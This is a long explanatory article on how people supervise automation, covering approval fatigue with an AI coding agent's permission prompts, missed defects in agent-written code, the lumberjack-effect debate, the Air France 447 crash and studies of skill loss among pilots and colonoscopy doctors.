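Most testers approved the dangerous command even near the beginning, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, although the decline looks like a vigilance decrement. Each tester saw only one such command, so the falling rate compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify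 replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error, but people evidently engage more with a whole plan than with one command among hundreds. This fits Bainbridge's view that a supervisor can judge a computer's decisions only at a higher level.

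Like approval, review can fail to catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its tests. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Many did check the code, but their checks were too general to expose the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps also missed small errors with large effects. Keeping supervisors busy with reviews therefore does not ensure that they will find errors.

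In interviews before the programming experiment, one of 12 regular AI users said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such users are trying to finish their own work while they supervise. The volunteers who missed the program's failures in 1993 also had other work to do while supervising, since they had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel.

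Many users respond by changing the settings to get fewer requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. The Decoder, citing the company's usage data from February 2026, reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps instead of 5%. They may have learned to save their attention for the moments that need it, which would be a sensible response to a reliable system. But these figures don't measure how many errors users caught, and a user can interrupt only when something looks wrong.

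## Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity: losing track of what the system is doing

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what the machine has been doing, what state it has left the process in, and what to do next. People who have neither controlled a process nor followed it closely often do this badly. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls their poor response out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and traces it to three weaknesses:

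- They don't notice that something is wrong, often because of complacency.
- They notice but don't understand what is wrong, because they have lost track of the system's state.
- They have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced, so they act late or wrongly even when they know what has happened.

Each weakness alone can spoil a response. Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of failures, understands 80% of those, and correctly handles 90% of the ones they understand. The supervisor then handles about 65% of all failures correctly. An alarm that made the supervisor notice every failure would raise this only to 72%.

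Sometimes there is no alarm. Chen, Wang and He (2026) study "silent failures", in which a self-driving car misses a hazard or plans a path into it but keeps driving without asking the driver to take over. The driver can detect such a failure only by understanding the traffic well enough to see that the car is about to do the wrong thing.

Operators also need longer to understand the situation than to take hold of the controls. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which drivers who had been looking away from the road needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. That is more than twice the average takeover time in driving experiments.

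Wickens gives two reasons why people who watch a system understand it less well than people who operate it. Many automated systems don't show what they are doing or why. People also remember their own actions better than actions they have only seen, which psychologists call the generation effect. In 1978, Slamecka and Graf showed that people remembered a word better if they had produced it from a hint than if they had just read it. Similarly, an operator who has moved a valve is more likely to remember its position than one who saw a program move it.

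### People who steer and people who watch

Kessel and Wickens (1982) had people either use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watch an autopilot do it. From time to time the cursor began to respond differently to the controls, and people had to report the change. Those who were steering noticed it sooner than those who were watching.

The people who steered probably had an advantage partly because they could feel the stick. But people who had practised by steering were also better at detecting changes when they later only watched than people who had practised by watching. They no longer had a stick to feel, so they must have learned something lasting about how the system behaved. Practice at watching gave no similar help to people who later steered. This supports Bainbridge's worry that an automated plant's first operators, who had run it by hand, may be better monitors than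 anyone trained afterwards.

Ephrath and Young (1981) found that whether manual control helped people detect failures depended on the task. In simple tracking, people who were in control detected failures faster. In simulated instrument landings, pilots detected them faster when the autopilot was flying, because flying by hand took attention they needed for the instruments.

People therefore learn more about a process when they control it themselves, but they have less time to look around. Automation is most likely to help them notice a failure when the manual task is very demanding and they use the freed attention to monitor. If they spend that attention on something else, they lose the information they got from controlling the process without monitoring it any better.

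### When the expert system stopped working

These experiments compared full control with none. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the steps in between, and asked whether a loss of situation awareness could explain why people do badly after a failure. Their participants made decisions about a car journey, such as which route to take, with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The help came at five levels:

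| Level | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Made every decision |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Chose, with or without the advice |
| Consent | Selected an option | Had to agree before it took effect |
| Veto | Selected an option and carried it out | Could object |
| Full automation | Selected an option and carried it out | Watched |

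The expert system then failed, and people had to make the remaining decisions themselves. Those who had only watched took longest to make their first decision, while those who had worked at the intermediate levels of automation were slowed less. Situation awareness followed much the same pattern and was lowest under full automation.

The awareness scores also showed that people at the automated levels could report the basic facts of the journey about as well as people who had worked by hand, but were worse at explaining what those facts meant for their goals. If they had stopped looking at the screen, they should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the distances and the traffic, but someone watching the computer choose can read the same numbers without working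 out what they imply.

Navigation was the participants' only task, so competing work cannot explain the result. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the program's failures, but they only had to spot an abnormal gauge. Endsley and Kiris's participants had to make a decision, and undivided attention was not enough to prepare them for it.

The experiment measured a delay in an artificial task where no one was in danger. Low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, the result appealed to designers because it suggested that a medium level of automation might keep most of the benefit while leaving people able to step in.

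### The lumberjack trade-off

Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to be conclusive on their own. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them to test whether a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

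The experiments measured everything from steering error to the time people took to find a fault, so the researchers could not average the results directly. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by outcome, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, τ (tau). If *A* pairs of systems come in the same order in both rankings, *B* pairs come in opposite orders, and there are *N* pairs altogether, then:

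τ = (*A* − *B*)/*N*

Four systems form six pairs. If five pairs agree and one disagrees, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of +1 means every step up in automation improved the outcome, and −1 means every step made it worse. The team calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the values, giving each experiment equal weight regardless of its size.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | *p*, one-tailed | *p*, two-tailed |
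|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.11 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. An average τ of +0.51 then corresponds to the more automated system doing better in about 75% of pairs. For return-to-manual performance, −0.34 corresponds to it doing worse in about 67% of pairs, and for situation awareness, in about 65%. These figures don't measure the size of the differences, because they are based on rankings, in which a half-second delay and a one-minute delay count the same.

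The *p* value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if automation had no effect. Onnasch and her colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the *p* value. One-tailed tests are reasonable when researchers have a firm prediction, but some of the experiments used to test this prediction had also inspired it. With the more usual two-tailed test, shown in the last column of the table, only the benefit for routine performance has a *p* value below the conventional limit of 0.05. The evidence that automation helps while it works is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more automation makes failures worse.

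The ranking method could also have hidden real effects. The team treated two systems as tied unless the original experiment had found a significant difference between them, so an experiment with too few people would tend to produce a correlation of zero. Including people who worked entirely by hand could have exaggerated the effect, because they counted as the lowest degree of automation. If they outperformed everyone else after a failure, the correlation would be negative even if the degree of automation made no difference among the others.

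#### Analysing information and choosing actions

The most practical result came from six experiments that compared systems on either side of the point where a machine goes from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. Automation's correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 in these experiments, and its correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also rejected the simple advice to prefer a medium level of automation, because each increase seemed to bring some extra risk.

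The correlation of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. These two gave values of about −0.8 and −1, and both came from the laboratory of two of the meta-analysis's authors. The result is promising, but other laboratories need to repeat it.

Wickens describes an experiment that shows why the boundary might matter. Volunteers at the University of Michigan guided a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use, which is difficult because it requires combining the views from three cameras. One group worked by hand, a second steered along an orange line marking the best path, and a third had an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly during practice and for six runs. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning for nearby obstacles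 also failed.

The autopilot produced the best performance on the runs where it worked and the worst on the run where it failed. The orange line helped less on the good runs but did very little harm on the bad one. Both groups received the same wrong guidance, but the people using the line were steering, so they had to keep looking at where the arm was going. Wickens stresses that the first failure is the most dangerous because it is completely unexpected. An experiment can measure a person's response to a first failure only once, since anyone who has seen the automation fail will watch it more closely.

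In another experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. People recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. They reported less workload and had higher situation awareness when the computer had been selecting among the options. These results don't fit the idea that people stay aware mainly by choosing. Carrying out the action may matter more, or the answer may depend on the task. An operator who types in a computer's recommended valve settings, as those at Yokkaichi did for six months, carries out the action without having chosen it, so the two explanations predict different things about how well that operator could take over.

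### The dispute over expert operators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Someone who learned a task that morning has much less knowledge to fall back on when the automation fails than a licensed operator with years of experience. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to licensed operators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presents four studies that led them to give up on this way of predicting performance.

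They then tested the prediction in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Eight licensed crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system. The crews worked manually in one condition and used a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation in the others. In each scenario, the crew had to deal with a valve that stuck open.

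The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports a large increase, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the relevant variation in the scores. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload.

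Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that their meta-analysis lacked professional operators in realistic settings. But they objected to the simulator study on five grounds:

- **The automation never failed.** A valve in the plant stuck, while the procedure system went on working. Help from a working system should make a plant fault easier to handle.
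- **The awareness test measured something else.** It asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- **The operators themselves felt out of the loop.** Their ratings got significantly worse as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- **Eight crews may have been too few** to reveal a difference in performance.
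- **There was no measure of routine performance,** so the study could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Endsley later supported most of these criticisms but disagreed about the stuck valve, which she considered typical of the events that surprise operators. She added that all four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. They also answered the awareness questions at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened, and they had no second task. In her view, automation can free people to take in more information at first, but this gain disappears when other work competes for their attention.

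*The Harder They Fall?* (2020) was Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to the five criticisms. In it they still warned designers that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. They have since argued that designers define "the automation" too narrowly when they insist that it worked as intended. In their view, an operator who loses the help they were relying on has experienced a failure, whichever component caused it.

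That argument is persuasive for an accident investigation, but it doesn't solve the problem with the experiment, which is that the crews never lost the help of the procedure system. In their earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed what appears to be the same result under routine performance and left the entry for return-to-manual performance blank. The study gives good reason to think that reliable computerised procedures don't harm an expert crew's handling of a plant fault, but it provides little evidence about what the crew would do if the procedure system gave them a wrong instruction.

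The small number of crews is also a serious weakness. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the typical variation between crews. The study would probably have missed an effect half that size, which could matter a great deal in a real plant.

But the sceptics are right that there is little evidence on the other side. Only one experiment with professionals in the 2014 analysis measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no significant effect among 20 air traffic controllers. Endsley points out that the controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than without one (*p* = 0.14), and she reads similar trends in other small studies as support for the lumberjack effect. These results are compatible with the effect, but they are too weak to be good evidence for it.

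She also cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, in which 58% of the crews had lost awareness or were out of the loop. These cases show that the problem occurs among experts. But accident reports don't show how often it occurs, so they can't show whether it becomes more common as the degree of automation rises.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning think that anyone who offers designers a prediction must show that it holds in settings like the designers' own. Endsley replies that the lumberjack effect concerns probabilities, so a few studies that don't find it do not refute it. Both positions are reasonable, but testing a prediction about probabilities still requires enough data to show whether the probability changes.

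Such data would be hard to collect. In a convincing test, the support system itself would fail without warning, and researchers would use only the first failure each crew faced. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) between two degrees of automation, they would need about 64 crews for each. With three people in a crew, that is 384 licensed operators.

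Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether real systems can be ranked by degree of automation. They describe airlines that first gave their pilots a simple scale of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and navigation computer on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes. If a cockpit has no single degree of automation, an airline can't use the lumberjack effect to choose among these combinations, even if the effect holds for simpler systems.

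Researchers agree more about how experiments should change. Skraaning and Jamieson later called for more realistic kinds of automation failure, and none of the 15 commentaries published in response defended the usual practice of making the automation suddenly stop. Shayne Loft, who studies automation in aviation and defence, noted that volunteers in most experiments can learn only how often the automation fails. People who use a system for years also learn where and when it is likely to fail, so they can prepare. That knowledge may protect experts from some of the effect found in students, though it would not help with a failure nobody had seen before.

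### Feeling aware

A driving study at Macquarie University in Australia suggests that supervisors often can't tell when they have lost track of a system, so they may not know to ask for time or help. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports that people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their situation awareness higher than those without it, but responded to hazards later.

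The drivers travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could have anticipated, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and to sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. George Nasser, who led the study, attributes this to drivers' inaccurate ideas of what the automated system does. Part of the delay may instead come from drivers who see the pedestrian at once but wait to find out whether the car will brake, which would look the same as seeing the pedestrian late. Waiting would still be dangerous if the car had not detected the pedestrian, but the remedy would be different, because the driver would need to know what the car has detected.

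People may feel more aware with automation because they are less busy. A passenger on a smooth journey meets none of the small surprises that keep showing the person steering what they don't know.

The result also complicates the dispute over the nuclear operators. Wickens and colleagues gave weight to the crews' feeling of being out of the loop, but the Macquarie drivers felt well informed when they were not. The crews could have made the opposite error and underrated their awareness. Expert crews may judge their awareness more accurately than ordinary drivers do, but their ratings can't replace a test of what they know.

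In Endsley's test of situation awareness, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask about the current situation, such as which of two aircraft is higher. Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict performance. In 2024, de Winter and Eisma cited reviews that had found only weak correlations between scores and performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects their criticism as selective. Endsley cites two studies in which people with better awareness took over faster after an automation problem. A weak correlation is not surprising, since a person can understand a situation but lack the skill to deal with it, or make the right move by luck. But it does mean that a fall in awareness scores does not by itself prove that people will handle a failure worse.

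### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the next four minutes and 23 seconds from the flight recorders.

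| Time | Seconds after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, the aircraft rolls right, and a displayed speed drops from 275 to 60 knots | One pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | Nose rising | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | The second pilot has asked the first several times to descend |
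| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The first pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree | He continues to pull up |
| About 2:11:42 | 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; the speeds become invalid and the warning stops | The captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The speeds become valid again and the warning restarts | The first pilot pushes the nose down |
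| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recording ends | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees above the horizon. Holding roughly that angle at the usual engine power would have kept the flight close to level until the correct speeds returned, which took only 29 seconds on the left-hand display.

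The crew readily noticed that the automation had stopped. The pilot said almost at once that he had the controls, and within 11 seconds his colleague had identified the missing speeds and the change in the flight-control system, which no longer fully protected against a stall. Faster reactions would not have saved them. They did not respond effectively to the stall warning, even when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

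The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The speed displays were wrong and then right again, and the pilots had no simple way to know when to trust them again. The stall warning was even more misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall because the computers had rejected the speed readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. To anyone who didn't know why it had stopped, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall. The captain entered the cockpit at about the moment the warning stopped, so he had missed the events that would have explained the instrument readings.

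The pilot intervened quickly but wrongly, pulling back on the stick as soon as he took control and again later while the stall warning sounded. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) discusses one possible reason. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, may have been indicating a climb. If so, he was following a part of the automation that was still working from bad data. The BEA, quoted in *Flying*, described the result as "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

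Supervising an autopilot does not explain all of this. The co-pilots were still paying attention in the minutes before the disconnection. They discussed the weather and the temperature, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned about 12 degrees to the left and slowed down. They knew a good deal about the flight, but they had not been holding the aircraft level themselves, so they had no recent feel for how little movement the stick needed. Poor displays and contradictory warnings would also have confused a pilot who had been flying by hand. The first pull on the stick is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding that developed later. Surprise may explain it, or a lack of practice in hand-flying at 35,000 feet, where the autopilot normally flies the aircraft.

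## Which skills are lost when machines do the work

The Air France co-pilot who pulled the nose up may have lost the skill of flying by hand at 35,000 feet through lack of practice, never learned it well, or had it but failed to use it because the alarms startled him. The flight recorder data would look the same in each case.

People often use "deskilling" for three problems that have different remedies. Skill decay is the loss of a skill that a person once had, and practice can restore it. A person who never acquired the skill has to learn it from the beginning. Someone who still has the skill but has got used to leaving the work to a machine may only need a reason to pay attention again.

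### How to tell decay from other causes

The obvious test is to measure how well people work unaided, give them the automation for some months, and then measure their unaided work again. A comparison group that goes on working by hand is also necessary, because people may improve with practice or find the second test harder. Suppose both groups score 80 points at the start. Six months later, the automation group scores 70 and the manual group scores 84. The effect of automation is:

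(70 − 80) − (84 − 80) = −14

Of the 14-point gap, ten points are skill that people lost and four are improvement they missed. Researchers who tested people only at the end would find the gap but could not separate the two parts, and those who had no manual group would find only the loss.

The ten-point drop could still come from skill decay or from a change in behaviour. To find out which, researchers can tell people that the next test matters, ask for their full effort, and then measure how much practice they need to regain their old score.

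| Cause | Unaided score before automation | First unaided score afterwards | Score with full effort | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Good | Poor | Still poor | Some, but less than a beginner needs |
| Skill never acquired | Poor | Poor | Poor | As much as a beginner needs |
| Changed behaviour | Good | Poor | Good | None |

Airlines and hospitals can't easily run a controlled test of skill loss, since they would have to withhold useful equipment from some of their staff for months. Most of the evidence from working professionals therefore comes from weaker study designs.

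### Pilots without their computers

An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) isolated skill decay better than most. They trained pilots to fly competently on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These skills include remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which remain, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising an abnormal situation.

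Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to computers. Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested what remained of their manual skills. In the study, published in 2014, 16 working pilots of the Boeing 747-400 spent about five hours in a simulator. They had an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying behind them, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew with three amounts of help:

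- The autopilot flew the aircraft.
- The pilot handled the controls by following the flight director, while an automatic system set the thrust.
- The pilot flew on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and setting the thrust by hand.

The pilots made few serious errors when flying an approach on raw data. One of the 16 strayed fully off the line to the runway and two strayed off the descent path, but they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Pilots missed 3 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots.

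Pilots did less well on missed approaches, in which they abandon a landing and climb away. The paper's table shows that they missed 12 of 32 speed targets on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director, although the text reverses the two conditions. Casner's team concluded that the pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill and were only rusty. That seems right for ordinary flying, but less so for the busiest minutes, such as a missed approach.

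The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Tuning in the beacon and setting the course to it | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
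| Stopping the descent at the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes when consulting the chart, judging where they were and working out what had to happen next. The flight management computer normally does these tasks. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

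Finally, the team switched off the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments and made three kinds of instrument fail.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
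| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed every fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots trusted the false readings until the stall warning went off. Unlike the Air France crew, 14 of them lowered the nose at the first warning, though only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other half had 4 to 13.

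These results fit the four-month experiment, but they are weaker evidence of decay. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so the researchers had to rely on the pilots' memories of their training. Three of the 16 did not recall much training in handling puzzling instrument readings, and may never have acquired that skill. The test was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the researchers had told the co-pilot, who was working for them, not to point out mistakes.

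The pilots had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven of them sometimes flew with the autopilot off, two sometimes flew on raw data, and none navigated by beacon. Their navigation may therefore have been worse because they never practised it, rather than because cognitive skills fade faster. The 1971 experiment helps separate these explanations because its pilots had practised neither kind of skill for four months, and their cognitive skills still declined more.

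### What pilots think about while the autopilot flies

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they handled the controls with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew on raw data.

Pilots who reported more mind-wandering did not handle the aircraft worse, but they made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). A correlation of 0.56 means that differences in mind-wandering account for about 31% of the variation in navigation errors (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

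Casner's team suggests that some pilots use the time the computer saves to follow the flight, which keeps their navigation skills alive, while others stop following and lose them. If so, pilots could keep these skills with the automation on, by doing the computer's work in their heads alongside it. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be between about 0.09 and 0.83. Some people may also be more distractible, and so both daydream while the autopilot flies and lose their place on the chart without having lost any skill.

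### Loss of fine control

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that recent practice mattered more to pilots' hand-flying accuracy than total flying experience or years since flight school. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand on raw data, and the researchers measured how far each one deviated from the ideal path. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew significantly less accurately, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers examined. A long-haul captain can have thousands more hours than a short-haul first officer but far fewer recent landings.

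The paper's subtitle attributes this erosion to automation, but the comparison can't separate automation's effect from other causes. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. Short-haul pilots also use autopilots, yet they flew better. The pilots also weren't randomly assigned to their fleets. The result is good evidence that fine control depends on recent practice, but weaker evidence that automation causes the lack of practice.

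The two simulator studies measured different things, which probably explains most of their disagreement. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as a needle moving all the way to the edge of its dial. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged all deviations, including small ones. For example, a practised pilot's deviations from the descent path might vary around zero with a standard deviation of 30% of the dial's full scale. If lack of practice raises this to 40%, the average deviation grows by a third, but the needle is still at the edge only about 1.2% of the time, up from about 0.1%. The pilot's skill would therefore appear intact by the first measure and eroded by the second, with both results correct.

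Casner's sample was also too small to rule out a serious loss of skill. Two of the 16 pilots left the descent path while flying on raw data, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 38%. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots lose precision without practice but can still fly the aircraft.

### Doctors who find fewer growths without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

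Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed the examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

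The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

But other things had changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The computer scientist Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence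 in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. She also suspects that the adjustment missed some differences between the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal changes and other trends over time as further possible explanations.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. The researchers cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20%. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, examinations with AI should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients. The actual rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. The later rates with and without AI could both be low because the patients or the workload had changed, or because the doctors had begun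 to search less carefully even with the software on. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to question trials that compare examinations with and without AI. If doctors who use AI get worse without it, their unaided examinations will be worse than they used to be, and the trials will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

#### Lost skill or changed habits

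Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. They were still using the software on other days, and someone used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

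van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, proposed a more favourable kind of change, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort on spotting every growth and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and judging which growths matter. If that had happened in Poland, doctors should have gone on finding the dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did stay the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. But these growths are so rare that a rise or fall of almost half would also fit the data.

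In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori accurately described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

#### Studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it had installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients matched on their characteristics, half of them examined with AI. For each group, they kept a running total of how far detection was above or below an expected level, which shows a gradual change sooner than yearly averages do. Without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

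Over three years, the doctors could have learned a good deal from ordinary experience, and that could have hidden a loss of skill. The centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so there was no way to tell how much the doctors would have improved without it. The study is therefore evidence against a large, lasting decline, but it can't rule out a small one.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In the rooms without AI, doctors found larger adenomas more often, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But doctors seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so the two groups of patients may instead have differed despite the matching. Either way, the finding concerns what happens while the software is on and doesn't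 show how well doctors can work without it.

The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

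| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, to 0.69.

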